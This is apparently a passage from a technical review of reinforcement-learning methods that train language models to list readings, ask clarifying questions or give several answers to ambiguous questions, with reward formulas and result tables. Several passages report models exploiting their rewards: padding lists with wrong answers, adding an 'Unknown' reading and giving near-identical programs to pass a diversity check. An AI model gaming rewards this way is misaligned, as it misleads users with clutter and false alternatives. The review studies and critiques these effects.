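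How often that is the case depends on the training data. In *Abg-CoQA*, a set of conversations about short passages, 741 of the 6,468 training questions (11%) are ambiguous. Saparina and Lapata repeated the ambiguous ones until they made up three quarters of the training examples. For a model that can't tell ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones, this changes the better choice from giving one answer to giving two.

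### How many readings the trained model finds

*Full coverage* is the share of ambiguous questions for which the model finds every reference answer. The table compares the trained model with two prompted models that received the same instructions and with a supervised model trained to copy reference outputs.

| Full coverage | Abg-CoQA | Ambrosia | AmbiQT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, 4 billion parameters | 45.5% | 3.8% | 9.3% |
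| Prompted, 235 billion parameters | 45.5% | 18.3% | 38.2% |
| Supervised training, 4 billion | 20.3% | 58.8% | 9.1% |
| IntentRL, 4 billion | 61.0% | 74.1% | 49.1% |

*Ambrosia*, which Saparina and Lapata published in 2024, contains questions that a model has to turn into database queries. They are ambiguous in one of three ways:

- *Scope.* "What activities does each gym offer?" could ask for the classes that all gyms have in common, or for a separate list for each gym.
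- *Attachment.* In a request for "the writers and editors on a work-for-hire", the contract type could apply to both groups or only to the editors.
- *Vagueness.* "Who issued CD Special?" could ask for a bank, a branch or both.

When the dataset came out, the best model tested, Llama 3-70B, found 31% of the correct queries for ambiguous questions and 66% for clear ones. More recent models still missed many readings when simply prompted. GPT-5.4 reached full coverage on 16.0% of the ambiguous questions at the highest reasoning setting tested, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 14.5%.

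The rise from 3.8% to 74.1% overstates how much the model learned about ambiguity. The instructions to list readings seem to have hurt the untrained model's performance even on clear questions. It found the right query for only 22.0% of them with those instructions, compared with 56.3% when simply asked for a query. Part of the gain must therefore come from learning to write correct queries in the required format. Supervised training is a fairer baseline, and IntentRL beats it by 15 points.

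AmbiQT is the best test of whether the skill carries over to new material, because the models trained on Ambrosia had never seen it. Its databases are more complex than Ambrosia's, and many of its ambiguities are of different kinds, such as two columns that could both hold a student's ID. Supervised training gave no improvement over the untrained model on AmbiQT, while IntentRL found every reading for about half of the questions.

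Sampling a model repeatedly is not a substitute for this training. Saparina and Lapata drew ten answers per question from the untrained model, using a prompt that didn't mention ambiguity. The model kept giving the same reading, so the ten answers together covered every reading for 18.7% of ambiguous Abg-CoQA questions and for none of the ambiguous Ambrosia questions.

The reward doesn't depend on the text that describes each reading, so nothing directly trains the model to describe the readings well. Saparina and Lapata therefore asked people to check 172 pairs of readings and answers, with three people judging each pair. These annotators judged that the description fitted its answer in 90.0% of cases on Abg-CoQA and 91.7% on Ambrosia.

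A description can fit its query and still not help the user choose. One Ambrosia request asks for "horror films and thriller films with a budget of 20 million", where the budget could apply to both genres or only to thrillers. Of the model's five queries, the first and third cover the two readings, because one has brackets that the other lacks. But their descriptions mean nearly the same thing, so a user couldn't tell from them which query applies the budget to horror films. The second query requires a single database row to have two genres, so it can never return a film.

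### Extra answers to clear questions

On clear questions, the precision reward should train the model to stop listing. On Abg-CoQA it didn't. A language model acting as judge produced these scores:

| | Recall, ambiguous | Precision, ambiguous | Recall, clear | Precision, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, 4 billion | 62.3% | 42.7% | 77.7% | 40.6% |
| Supervised training | 48.1% | 70.3% | 77.6% | 70.6% |
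| IntentRL | 78.1% | 53.5% | 90.9% | 40.7% |
| IntentRL without rebalancing | 45.8% | 81.3% | 82.1% | 82.1% |

IntentRL's precision on clear questions, which have a single correct answer, was 40.7%, almost exactly the same as the untrained model's. IntentRL nearly always listed the correct answer, but about three in five of the answers it listed were wrong. Reinforcement learning made the model better at finding correct answers but no better at leaving out wrong ones.

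The last row shows that rebalancing is largely responsible. Without it, precision on clear questions doubled to 82.1%. Recall was the same, which suggests that the model gave a single answer to nearly every clear question. But it did much the same on ambiguous questions, where full coverage fell from 61.0% to 15.5%. Saparina and Lapata's explanation is that clear questions dominate what the model learns because they are easy and common in the original data. The payoffs worked out above are another reason.

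So the model seems to have learned roughly how many answers to give, more than it learned when to give several. A ratio between 11% and 75% might work better, but it would only change the balance within the same trade-off unless the model also got better at recognizing ambiguity.

The model also sometimes adds a reading such as "The question is ambiguous" with the answer "Unknown". This is consistent with the reward, because extra guesses on ambiguous questions are not penalized and "Unknown" is the correct answer to some training questions, so including it sometimes increases the reward.

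Saparina and Lapata argue that in safety-critical uses, offering too many plausible readings is better than silently committing to one that may be wrong. They add that a wrong answer is more useful with an explanation, because the user can see which reading it belongs to and reject it.

This is convincing for ambiguous questions, because reading one unnecessary line is a minor inconvenience when two readings are plausible and a mistake would be serious. It is less convincing for clear questions, where the extra entries are wrong answers next to the right one. Clear questions make up 932 of the 1,055 in the Abg-CoQA test set, so most of the lists users see would be of this kind. A user who asked a clear question knows which reading they meant, but a list of alternatives may make them doubt that the passage gives a definite answer.

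These rewards don't always lead to over-listing. On clear Ambrosia questions, precision was 74.7%, the same as with supervised training. Saparina and Lapata suggest that database queries are easier to learn from because a program can run them and check the result exactly, whereas word overlap is a rough measure. For example, "Poland" gets no credit as a match for "The early Polish state".

### Is a list better than a question?

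Saparina and Lapata also compare IntentRL with ACT, a method that trains models to ask. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Clarify*, start from conversations in which each assistant turn either asks a clarifying question or answers. For each turn, Gemini Ultra writes a rival that does the opposite, and the original counts as the better response. During training, the model also writes its own response:

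1. If the model asks where the original answers, or answers where the original asks, its response becomes the worse one in the pair.
2. If it makes the same choice as the original and asks a question, a simulated user replies and the conversation continues until the model answers.
3. If the final answer is close enough to the one correct outcome, the whole conversation becomes the better example in the pair. Otherwise it becomes the worse one.

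ACT therefore uses hidden-intent episodes. In one PACIFIC test conversation, the ACT model generated a question about which year the user meant, much as the CIGAsk model did.

On Abg-CoQA, IntentRL scored 83.0 and ACT 75.1 on a measure of how close in meaning the answers are to the references. Saparina and Lapata take this to suggest that listing readings can be more effective than clarifying over several turns. But the two systems differ in almost every respect:

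| | IntentRL | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters (2025) | Zephyr, 7 billion parameters (2023) |
| Training data | all 6,468 questions | 250 conversations |
| User | none | simulated by Gemini Ultra |
| What the scorer sees | up to five answers | the final answer of one conversation |

The most important difference may be in what is scored. ACT submits one answer, which is compared with one reference. IntentRL submits a list, and if the scorer keeps the best match for each reference, as the dataset's word-overlap score does, wrong entries don't lower the result. The 7.9-point gap could come from the newer model, the extra data or the more lenient scoring. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Gemini Ultra outscored their own trained model, reaching 77.5 with ten example conversations in its prompt and no additional training.

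ACT was also poor at deciding when to ask on this dataset. It chose correctly between asking and answering 86.2% of the time, while a model that never asked would be right about 88% of the time, because so few of the questions are ambiguous. On a score that weights the two choices equally, ACT reached 53.3, and never asking would get about 47. ACT asked few useful questions, so the comparison is mostly between a model that lists answers and one that gives a single answer.

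An appendix to the IntentRL paper has a better comparison, using related models and the same scores on both sides. In its clarification pipeline, a model lists the readings and then writes a question to tell them apart. A much larger 235-billion-parameter model writes every reply a user might give. The first model answers each reply separately, and the scorer pools the answers, much as Zhang, Knox and Choi did with their simulated users.

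| Full coverage on ambiguous questions | Abg-CoQA | Ambrosia |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model lists answers | 45.5% | 3.8% |
| Untrained model asks, without listing readings first | 36.6% | 8.4% |
| IntentRL lists answers | 61.0% | 74.1% |
| IntentRL lists readings, then asks | 55.3% | 63.4% |

With the IntentRL-trained model, listing beats asking by 5.7 points on Abg-CoQA and 10.7 on Ambrosia. This is better evidence than the comparison with ACT, but the test still favours listing because nobody trained the model to write clarifying questions or use the replies. The asking version also starts from the same list of readings and has several new chances to lose one. Saparina and Lapata found three ways this happened: the question addressed the wrong point, the simulated user missed a possible reply, or different replies led to the same answer.

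Coverage also doesn't measure how much effort each approach requires of the user. Someone who answers a clarifying question sees one answer, while someone who gets a list has to find theirs among up to five. The pipeline was slightly more precise on Abg-CoQA, at 56.4% against 53.5%. The experiment included only ambiguous questions, so it didn't measure the clutter that lists add when a question is clear. Saparina and Lapata acknowledge that they didn't ask users which format they prefer.

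They do identify one case where a list is clearly better. Someone who asks which other state ruled Silesia may never have seen the passage, so they may not know that the rulers changed and can't reply that they mean the one in the 14th century. Like the question about the ruler of France in 1830, this one calls for an answer that explains the alternatives.

The clearest result in the appendix is that a model has to find the readings before it can ask about them. When the untrained model wrote the questions but IntentRL supplied the readings, full coverage on Ambrosia rose from 6.1% to 59.5%. Training a model to list readings may therefore be useful even to a builder who wants it to ask questions.

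### Questions with only one official answer

IntentRL needs a dataset that already has several answers per question. Most question-answering datasets list only one, even when others would be correct. *A²SEARCH* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) looked for the missing answers and measured the effect of adding them to the training data.

One of their examples asks who owns the record label of the performer of the song "What Kind of Love". The performer, Rodney Crowell, released music on more than one label. The official answer is Warner Music Group, which owns one of them, but Sony Music Entertainment owns another. Suppose a model attempts this question 16 times and answers Warner in half the attempts and Sony in the other half. If only the official answer earns a reward, training makes the Sony attempts less likely, even though their research was just as sound. The model learns to guess which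 label the question writer had in mind, which it can't tell from the question.

To find such answers automatically, Zhang and colleagues took 49,938 questions from three datasets and followed four steps:

1. Five search models each made 16 attempts at every question, for nearly 4 million attempts in total.
2. A filter removed answers that meant the same as the official one. It also removed all of a model's attempts at a question if none of them found the official answer, because that model probably couldn't solve it. After the removal of duplicates, 208,829 attempts remained.
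3. Four language models checked whether the search results supported each new answer. An answer needed three votes out of four, and 19,529 attempts passed.
4. Another language model grouped different wordings of the same answer.

Two of the paper's authors checked 100 accepted answers at each vote threshold. They agreed with 64% of the answers that had at least one vote, 79% of those with at least two, 96% of those with at least three and 99% of those with all four.

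The search found alternative answers for 19.0% of the questions. The share was highest, at 27.6%, in MuSiQue, where answering requires several linked facts and each link is another place where the question can branch. These figures may be too low, since the method finds only answers that one of the five models reached.

Some of the alternatives don't come from a different reading. One question asks where a woman's husband died. The official answer is Constantinople, and the alternative is the Çırağan Palace, which is in Constantinople. Both are true under the same reading, so the question isn't ambiguous by Lee and colleagues' definition. Accepting either answer removes an unfair penalty, but rewarding a response for giving both trains the model to list a city and a building within it as if they were alternatives.

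### F1 over the set of answers

A²Search compares the model's list with the extended set of references using F1 over whole answers, so it penalizes both missing and extra answers. If at least one answer is right, the reward is

1 − *α*(1 − F1),

where *α* is 0.4. If all the answers are wrong, the reward is 0.1, provided that the model searched and used the right format.

For the record-label question, answering only "Warner" gives an F1 of 0.67 and earns 0.87. Naming both owners earns 1, and adding a wrong third owner lowers the F1 to 0.8 and the reward to 0.92. IntentRL's recall reward would not have penalized the wrong third answer. F1 also applies to every question, so clear and ambiguous ones can be scored by the same rule.

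The weight *α* sets how heavily the reward penalizes over-listing. Suppose a question has one correct answer, and the model has a best guess and a second guess. Adding the second guess lowers the reward if the first was right, but avoids the 0.1 the model would otherwise receive if the second was right. The middle columns of the table follow from the formula, and the last column gives the results when Zhang and colleagues trained models with each value of *α*.

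| *α* | Reward for one right and one wrong answer | The second guess is worth adding if its probability exceeds | Answers per question during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 8% of the first guess's | rose rapidly |
| 0.4 | 0.87 | 17% of the first guess's | settled at a moderate number |
| 0.8 | 0.73 | 42% of the first guess's | fell to almost one |

With *α* at 0.4, a model that assigns 60% probability to its first guess should add any second guess to which it assigns more than about 10%. This holds even if the question is clear and the model is only uncertain about the answer. The reward therefore encourages a model to list several answers when it is uncertain which is correct, as well as when the user could mean several things, and a reader can't tell the two kinds of list apart.

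In practice, A²Search's lists stayed short. The 7-billion-parameter model gave one answer to 75% of questions and 1.51 answers on average. On MuSiQue, which has the most alternatives, it averaged 2.26.

Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of the added answers by training a second model on the same questions with only the official answers. The model trained with the added answers averaged an F1 of 48.4 across four datasets of multi-step questions, compared with 44.4 for the second model. On AmbigQA, which neither had trained on, the scores were 48.1 and 44.6. A model trained directly on AmbigQA scored about as well there, at 47.5, but only 31.1 on the multi-step questions.

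The multi-step tests still accept only one official answer per question, so part of A²Search's gain may come from having more than one try. In a fairer comparison, where the single-answer model gets three attempts, the official answer appeared among them 49.8% of the time, against 51.2% for A²Search's single list. The tests also count valid alternatives as wrong, which lowers A²Search's precision. When Zhang and colleagues applied their checks to the MuSiQue test questions, 19.7% had another supported answer.

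### A fixed number of candidates

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, take the choice of how many answers to give away from the model. In their method, Multi-Answer RL, it must always give exactly *K* different answers, and the reward is the number that are correct:

*R* = Σ 1[*aᵢ* is in the set of correct answers],

where the sum runs over the *K* answers and each term is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. If two of the answers are the same, the whole response scores 0.

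What this reward trains depends on *K* and on *N*, the number of correct answers:

- If both are 1, it is ordinary correctness. The model gets 1 for the right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- If there is one correct answer and *K* is larger, the sum can't exceed 1, because the candidates all differ. The reward is then 1 if at least one of the *K* is right and 0 otherwise, a measure known as *pass@K*.
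- If there are several correct answers and *K* is no larger than *N*, the model does best when every candidate is correct.
- If *K* is at least *N*, the model does best by finding the whole set, and any places left over cost nothing.

Only the last two cases can involve several valid readings. With one correct answer, the list contains competing guesses about a single truth.

The experiments include both kinds. Each patient description in DDXPlus comes with a list of diagnoses that fit the symptoms. In one example, a 61-year-old man has chest pain and a fever and is coughing up blood. The model listed pulmonary embolism, pneumonia and tuberculosis. Only the last two are among the nine diagnoses on the reference list, so the reward is 2. HotPotQA-Modified consists of trivia questions that each have one correct answer, but Puri and colleagues removed one or both of the passages needed to find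 it. MBPP consists of short programming tasks that are clear but have many possible solutions.

All the experiments in the table use three candidates. The baseline is a model trained in the ordinary way to give one answer. The first column shows how it did when told to list three.

| | Coverage, ordinary training | Coverage, Multi-Answer RL | Single answer correct, ordinary training | First of three correct, Multi-Answer RL |
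|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | 0.67 | 0.79 | 50% | 42% |
| HotPotQA-Modified | 0.23 | 0.27 | 19% | 19% |
| MBPP | 0.95 | 1.35 | 29% | 49% |

The coverage figures are comparable only within a row. The paper defines coverage as the share of candidates that are correct, but it labels the results as a number of correct answers, and the MBPP figures are above 1.

Training on sets improved coverage in all three cases and reduced the number of tokens (pieces of words) needed to produce a set. On DDXPlus, one response with three diagnoses used 677 tokens, while three separate responses used 1,191 and often repeated a diagnosis.

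The lower accuracy of the first diagnosis matters if users read only the top of the list. The reward does not depend on the order of the answers, so the model gains nothing by putting its best one first. In the example, the wrong diagnosis came first. But the new reward may not be the cause, because the ordinary model's first diagnosis was also right only 42% of the time when it had to list three.

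A fixed *K* also prevents the model from treating a request as clear. If *K* is 3 and a question has one answer, at least two of the listed answers are wrong. IntentRL over-lists because of how its training data is balanced, whereas here the format causes it. Raising *K* from 2 to 5 on DDXPlus increased the number of correct diagnoses, but the share of the list that was correct fell from 0.78 to 0.62.

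To fix this, Puri and colleagues have the model state its confidence in each answer. A second version of the reward subtracts the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the answer's correctness, scored as 1 or 0. This worked well for diagnoses. On the trivia questions, however, the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1. A user who relied on those numbers would conclude that the right answer had to be on the list, when it was there less than 30% of the time.

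A model can also easily satisfy the requirement that answers differ without adding anything useful. Programs count as different if their code has a different structure. In one MBPP task, the model has to write a function that checks whether two numbers have the same number of digits. Two of its three programs convert both numbers to text and compare the lengths, and they differ only in which intermediate result they store. Like the near-identical film queries, they make the list longer without giving the user a real alternative.

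### Where covering fails

All three methods work best when a request has a few readings with short answers. IntentRL stops at five readings, and about 7% of AmbigQA questions have more. Saparina and Lapata suggest that clarifying questions may suit very vague requests better. This fits the earlier calculation, in which asking became better than covering every reading as the number of readings grew. A reward for recall doesn't help the model choose which five readings to include, because it counts a rare reading as much as a common one.

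Long outputs are a problem even when there are only two readings. A second date or diagnosis takes a few words, but a second version of a report takes several pages, and the user has to read enough of both to see how they differ. None of these experiments tests such outputs. During training, IntentRL limited the reasoning and all the answers to 2,500 tokens in total, and Multi-Answer RL limited them to 1,536.

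A model can't cover every reading when it has to act and the readings call for incompatible actions. The queries in Ambrosia only look things up, so a program could run all five and discard those that return the same result. But suppose a user writes, "Cancel the flights and hotels in Paris." They may want to cancel every flight or only the flights to Paris, and the model can't both cancel a flight to Rome and keep it. It can describe the two options and wait for the user to choose, much as Saparina and Lapata suggest presenting readings as multiple-choice options with room for a free reply. The list is then a clarifying question, which the user takes another turn to answer.

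## One hidden intent with guessing, covering and asking all allowed

Saparina and Lapata trained a model to list readings, and most of the other systems are trained to ask. Berant and colleagues train a single model, which they call a Steerable Grounding Policy, to list readings, ask or guess. Its choice depends on two numbers in the prompt, a penalty for each question and a penalty for each word. They made these adjustable because the best response depends on the situation. A driver using a voice assistant can't take in a long list and may prefer to answer a question, while other users would rather read a list.

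### A user who can pick from a list

Each episode has one hidden intent, which is given only to the simulated user. The assistant is given the original question and the two penalties. It may ask one clarifying question before giving either a single answer or a covering answer. The four possible sequences are answer, cover, ask then answer, and ask then cover.

The simulated user submits the final answer for scoring. If the assistant gave a single answer, the user submits it, even if it answers the wrong reading. If the assistant gave several, the user picks the one that fits the intended reading. In an example from the simulator's prompt, the user wants to know when the first Harry Potter book came out in the UK. The assistant gives 1997 for the UK edition, 1998 for the US edition and 2001 for the film, and the user submits "1997".

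That list gets full marks for accuracy without a question. So, as in the Georgia example, asking isn't necessarily the better choice when there is one hidden intent. The better choice is whichever carries the smaller penalty.

This tests the assistant only if the simulated user doesn't have the answer or doesn't use it. Berant and colleagues instruct the simulator to rely only on the assistant's answer. They also discard training conversations in which more than half the words of the submitted answer don't appear in what the assistant wrote. On PACIFIC, the simulator isn't given the financial document, so it can't get the answer from there.

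### The cost of a question and the cost of a word

The reward is

accuracy − *α* × (number of questions) − *β* × (number of words in the assistant's final answer).

In training, the penalty per question, *α*, is 0, 2 or 20, and the penalty per word, *β*, is 0.1, 0.7 or 5. These values make sense only because accuracy, measured by word-overlap F1, runs from 0 to 100. On the 0-to-1 scale of the Georgia example, the largest penalties are 0.2 per question and 0.05 per word. If a builder copied the original values but scored accuracy from 0 to 1, a question at *α* = 2 would subtract twice what a perfect answer adds, and the model would learn never to ask.

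The Louisville basketball question shows how the penalties change the best response. Suppose both readings are equally likely and the model has a 30% chance of knowing the answer to either one. A guess such as "Two" is one word long, while an answer that covers both readings, such as "The men's team has two, the women's team has none", is ten. Guessing averages 15% accuracy, because the model must both pick the right reading and know the answer, while covering and asking average 30%.

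| Costs | Direct answer | Covering answer | Question, then answer | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *α* = 2, *β* = 5 | 10 | −20 | **23** | ask |
| *α* = 20, *β* = 0.1 | 14.9 | **29** | 9.9 | cover |
| *α* = 20, *β* = 5 | **10** | −20 | 5 | answer directly |

The result in the last row holds only because the model doesn't always know both answers. If it did, asking would score 75 there, against 50 for covering and 45 for guessing, and none of the nine pairs of training penalties would make guessing the best response to this question. A policy trained with a weak model may therefore guess too often for a stronger one, even if the penalties stay the same.

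### How lucky guesses get into the training data

Training consists of three rounds of the self-training described at the start. The danger comes from how the program picks training conversations. The next table uses the highest penalties, *α* = 20 and *β* = 5, and a model that knows both Louisville answers.

| Conversation | User means the men's team | User means the women's team | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
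| Guesses "Two" | 95 | −5 | 45 |
| Guesses "None" | −5 | 95 | 45 |
| Covers both | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Asks, then answers | 75 | 75 | 75 |

If the program kept the highest-scoring conversation for each user, it would keep a guess both times, because a lucky guess scores 95 and asking can't score more than 75. The training data would then consist of guesses that happened to be right. A model that imitated them would average 45 in use, since it can't choose which user it gets.

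Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, found the same fault in models that learn by imitating successful episodes. In their simplest example, one action always gives a reward of 1 and two others are gambles that lose on average. A third of the episodes with a reward of 1 came from a gamble whose average reward is −2.5. A model that imitates those episodes gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17. More data doesn't help, because the losing gambles are still excluded. They fix this by grouping episodes so that luck doesn't affect which group an episode falls into, then judging each episode by its group's average.

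Berant and colleagues group conversations by their sequence of actions:

1. For each question and each pair of costs, the program sorts the conversations into the four possible sequences.
2. It averages the reward of each sequence within each reading, and then across readings.
3. It picks the sequence with the highest average, which in the table is asking and then answering.
4. For each reading, it keeps the best conversation that follows this sequence, and the model trains on the assistant's part of it.

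They generate 192 conversations at a time so that each average rests on about five of them.

The averaging keeps luck from skewing the choice between guessing, covering and asking, but not the choice between two questions, because step 4 goes back to picking single conversations. If the model asks something useless about Louisville and then happens to guess "Two", the conversation scores 75, the same as one with a good question.

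A filter at the earlier stage may also let lucky guesses raise the average for guessing. Before computing the averages, the program discards conversations with an F1 below 0.1 on AmbigQA or 0.4 on PACIFIC (evidently on the 0-to-1 scale). Wrong guesses have an F1 of 0 in the Louisville example, so the filter removes them. If the model guesses "Two" half the time and "None" the other half, only the correct guesses remain for each reading, and the average for guessing rises from 45 to 95, above the average for asking. If it always guesses "Two", no guesses remain for the women's team, and the result depends on how the program counts a reading with no conversations left. *Don't lie to your friends* avoids this problem by applying its threshold to the average reward of the best sequence, which the failed attempts have already lowered. The trained model still asks often, so the filter can't have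 cancelled the averaging altogether, but it could explain some of the guessing.

### What the trained model gained

Berant and colleagues tested the method on 382 AmbigQA questions and 640 PACIFIC questions, with Gemma 2 9B as both the assistant and the user. Each cell below gives the average reward over all nine pairs of costs, with F1 in brackets. The two prompted systems received the costs and the reward formula but no training. One of them also wrote out an estimate of each action's reward before choosing. The next four rows show untrained models that each follow a fixed sequence of actions.

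| | AmbigQA, ambiguous | AmbigQA, clear | PACIFIC, ambiguous | PACIFIC, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | −34.5 (16.2) | −15.0 (33.1) | 11.5 (55.3) | 42.4 (69.5) |
| Prompted, with reasoning | −20.1 (16.4) | −5.0 (29.1) | 33.0 (50.0) | 52.1 (68.4) |
| Always answers | 1.3 (14.3) | 26.7 (35.6) | 42.4 (52.3) | 56.9 (71.5) |
| Always asks, then answers | −9.6 (16.3) | 8.9 (31.9) | 45.5 (62.7) | 46.9 (68.9) |
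| Always covers | −46.5 (15.7) | −25.4 (33.8) | −21.4 (54.6) | −4.0 (63.3) |
| Always asks, then covers | −50.6 (16.9) | −35.3 (32.3) | −16.2 (56.7) | −22.3 (57.8) |
| Trained | 6.6 (19.9) | 31.4 (41.3) | 54.3 (65.7) | 65.7 (79.5) |
| Trained, best sequence in hindsight | 15.8 (23.1) | 42.1 (48.7) | 65.2 (73.9) | 71.0 (83.6) |

The trained model beat every prompted and fixed policy in all four columns, on both reward and F1. Both prompted systems earned less reward than a model that simply answered every question.

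The very low rewards for covering come mostly from the per-word penalty, *β*. Its average is 1.93, so the gap between F1 and reward implies that the untrained model's covering answers to ambiguous AmbigQA questions were about 32 words long. At *β* = 5, an answer of that length loses 160 points. Even with a small penalty, covering would have helped little, because it raised F1 by only 1.3 points over guessing. A list helps the user only if it includes the right answer for their reading, and this model often didn't know that answer.

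Much of the trained model's advantage has little to do with ambiguity. On AmbigQA, it scored 4.6 points higher than the model that always answers on clear questions, where the user has only one thing in mind, and 5.3 points higher on ambiguous ones. On PACIFIC, the gains were 8.8 and 11.9 points. Training on successful conversations also teaches a model to give short answers in the expected form, which helps with every question.

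A rough calculation supports this. If the untrained model asked on every PACIFIC question when *α* is 0 or 2 and answered directly when it is 20, it would earn about 52 on average, judging by the table. Always answering earns 50, and the trained model earns 60. Switching between two fixed policies therefore gives only about a fifth of the trained model's gain over always answering. The rest has to come from better answers, better clarifying questions and deciding case by case whether to ask.

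Some questions clearly did improve. One PACIFIC user asks in which year "Transition costs and project assets" were below 100 million. The company's table has two rows with that name, one under "other current assets" and one under "other assets". The trained model asked which category the user meant and correctly answered 2020. The prompted model asked what the user meant by "less than 100 million", got no useful information and answered 2018.

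The hindsight row probably overstates how much more the trained model could gain by always choosing the best sequence, which it puts at 5 to 11 points. In testing, Berant and colleagues ran 64 conversations instead of the 192 they ran in training, which leaves about two for each combination of costs and sequence. Choosing the best of four averages based on so few conversations selects for luck as well as quality, just as keeping the best single conversation does.

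The gains that Zhang, Knox and Choi found on single-answer questions may have come from their simulated users' hints. Berant and colleagues' user doesn't have the expected answer, and always asking lowered F1 on clear questions by 3.7 points on AmbigQA and 2.7 on PACIFIC. We would expect this drop if hints produced much of the earlier gain, but the comparison isn't clean because the models differ and Berant and colleagues' model wasn't trained to ask.

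### When the model asks and covers

| | Asks, ambiguous | Asks, clear | Covers, ambiguous | Covers, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, prompted | 66.8% | 64.8% | 63.9% | 58.1% |
| AmbigQA, prompted with reasoning | 53.9% | 48.3% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| AmbigQA, trained | 40.3% | 26.5% | 18.2% | 14.0% |
| PACIFIC, prompted | 18.0% | 4.8% | 47.2% | 19.2% |
| PACIFIC, prompted with reasoning | 16.5% | 4.9% | 16.2% | 7.2% |
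| PACIFIC, trained | 42.9% | 20.6% | 14.6% | 9.3% |

On AmbigQA, the prompted model asked for clarification almost as often on clear questions as on ambiguous ones. Training cut both rates and widened the gap between them. On PACIFIC, the prompted models asked too rarely. Training more than doubled the ask rate on ambiguous questions, but it also raised the rate on clear ones from about 5% to 21%. These needless questions are a smaller failure than they appear, because asking carried no penalty in a third of the episodes and a penalty of only 2 points in another third.

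These rates average over all the costs, so they don't show whether a model takes the costs into account. The prompted models didn't do so. On AmbigQA, the one without written reasoning responded in the wrong direction, asking more often when questions had a higher cost and covering more often when words did. With written reasoning, the rates stayed flat. On PACIFIC, neither version reacted to the costs. The trained model asked less as *α* rose and covered less as *β* rose on both datasets.

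A run with a smaller base model gives an idea of the size of the effect:

| | *α* = 0 | *α* = 2 | *α* = 20 | *β* = 0.1 | *β* = 0.7 | *β* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Asks | Asks | Asks | Covers | Covers | Covers |
| Prompted | 19.8% | 17.9% | 17.4% | 19.4% | 18.7% | 18.8% |
| Prompted, with reasoning | 36.8% | 36.1% | 35.5% | 18.9% | 19.1% | 18.9% |
| Trained | 35.4% | 29.4% | 12.2% | 30.3% | 24.8% | 12.6% |

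The worked examples in the reasoning prompt may explain why the model overused questions and lists on AmbigQA. They assume that accuracy is 100 when the reading is known and 50 when the model guesses, so asking is worth 50 points, more than the penalty for any question. Asking raised the untrained model's F1 on ambiguous AmbigQA questions by only 2 points. But the examples don't explain the flat rates, because a model using those numbers should still switch from asking to covering as *α* rises. Berant and colleagues conclude that the model has no native ability to reason about numerical penalties.

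Other experiments have found the same insensitivity when a model must choose between answering and abstaining. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models rarely abstained even when the prompt set a high penalty for errors, and telling them to base the decision on their own confidence made almost no difference. Applying the optimal rule to that confidence could improve their scores. Dong and colleagues' value-of-information formula takes a similar approach to clarifying questions and requires no training.

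Some prompted models are good at clarification. Gemma 2 9B dates from 2024, and newer models can do well without special training. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) is a benchmark that scores whole conversations by reward and cost. On it, GPT-4.1 came close to the best possible reward without special training, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro had a lower normalized regret, which measures how far a model falls short of the best policy. But a model can do well at one set of costs without adapting when the costs change, and Berant and colleagues report that strong prompted models also failed to adapt.

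### Costs the model has not seen

Berant and colleagues also tested the trained model with costs absent from its training. They varied *α* with *β* fixed at 5, and *β* with *α* fixed at 20. The model still asked less often as *α* rose and covered less often as *β* rose, and at each new value the rates lay between those for the neighbouring training values. So the model responds to the size of the costs and hasn't just memorized the nine training settings.

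This is evidence that the model can interpolate between known penalties, which is easier than handling much higher ones. It also concerns only overall rates. A rate can fall smoothly while the model's behavior shifts in the wrong direction on individual questions, for example if it answers directly at a low *α* but asks for clarification on the same question at a high one.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, made that finer check for abstention, and the results were less encouraging. Moon gave open models a threshold and told them to answer only if their chance of being right exceeded it. On up to 40% of a model's questions, its decisions at different thresholds contradicted each other. For example, it declined at a low threshold but answered at a higher one. Moon then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on two thresholds, and it didn't follow new ones consistently.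 A version trained on four answered less as the threshold rose, similar to the falling rates in Berant and colleagues' test. It still failed a test fixed in advance, mainly because its decisions didn't agree well enough with the rule it had learned from. Berant and colleagues' model might do better on such a test, but its smooth average rates aren't enough to show that.

### One question, two costs and equal odds

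The method needs someone to supply *α* and *β*. Berant and colleagues suggest inferring them from users' preferences or feedback, but leave this to future work. This is a large gap, since users don't tell an assistant that being asked a question is as bad for them as losing 20 points of accuracy. In Tsvilodub and colleagues' bartender experiment, participants adjusted to such trade-offs without seeing any numbers. For instance, when the menu was long but the customer's taste was clear, more of them listed only the drinks that fitted it. A single *α* also applies the same penalty to every question, although "Book or film?" is much easier to answer than a question about accounting categories.

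The experiments treat all readings as equally likely, which affects both how the model guesses and the estimated value of asking. When a direct answer is the best sequence, the program keeps one successful conversation for each reading, so the training data may pair the Louisville question with "Two" in one example and "None" in another. Nothing in the prompt distinguishes the two cases, so this training pushes the model to spread its guesses. That does no harm if the readings are equally likely. But if 80% of users mean the men's team, a model that gives each answer half the time is right for 50% of users, while one that always says "Two" is right for 80%. The formula for choosing a sequence can use the true probabilities, but a builder would also have to weight the training examples by them.

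Berant and colleagues allow one question per conversation because, they say, a query usually has only one ambiguous aspect. Their Harry Potter example has two, since the user could mean the book or the film, and the UK or the US edition. After asking whether the user means the book or the film, the assistant can still give both the UK and US dates, so the limit matters less than it would if covering answers weren't allowed. But with only one question, the model never learns when to stop asking, which was the hard part for the shop assistant and the picture model.

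Stating an assumption can't help here, because the user has no way to object. In another example from the simulator's prompt, the assistant says it thinks the user means the Harry Potter film, which came out in 2001. The user wanted the UK book but has to submit "2001". The extra words also lower the score. At *β* = 5, adding "assuming you mean the film" to a bare date takes off 25 points, more than the largest penalty for a question.

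## Stating an assumption and letting the user correct it

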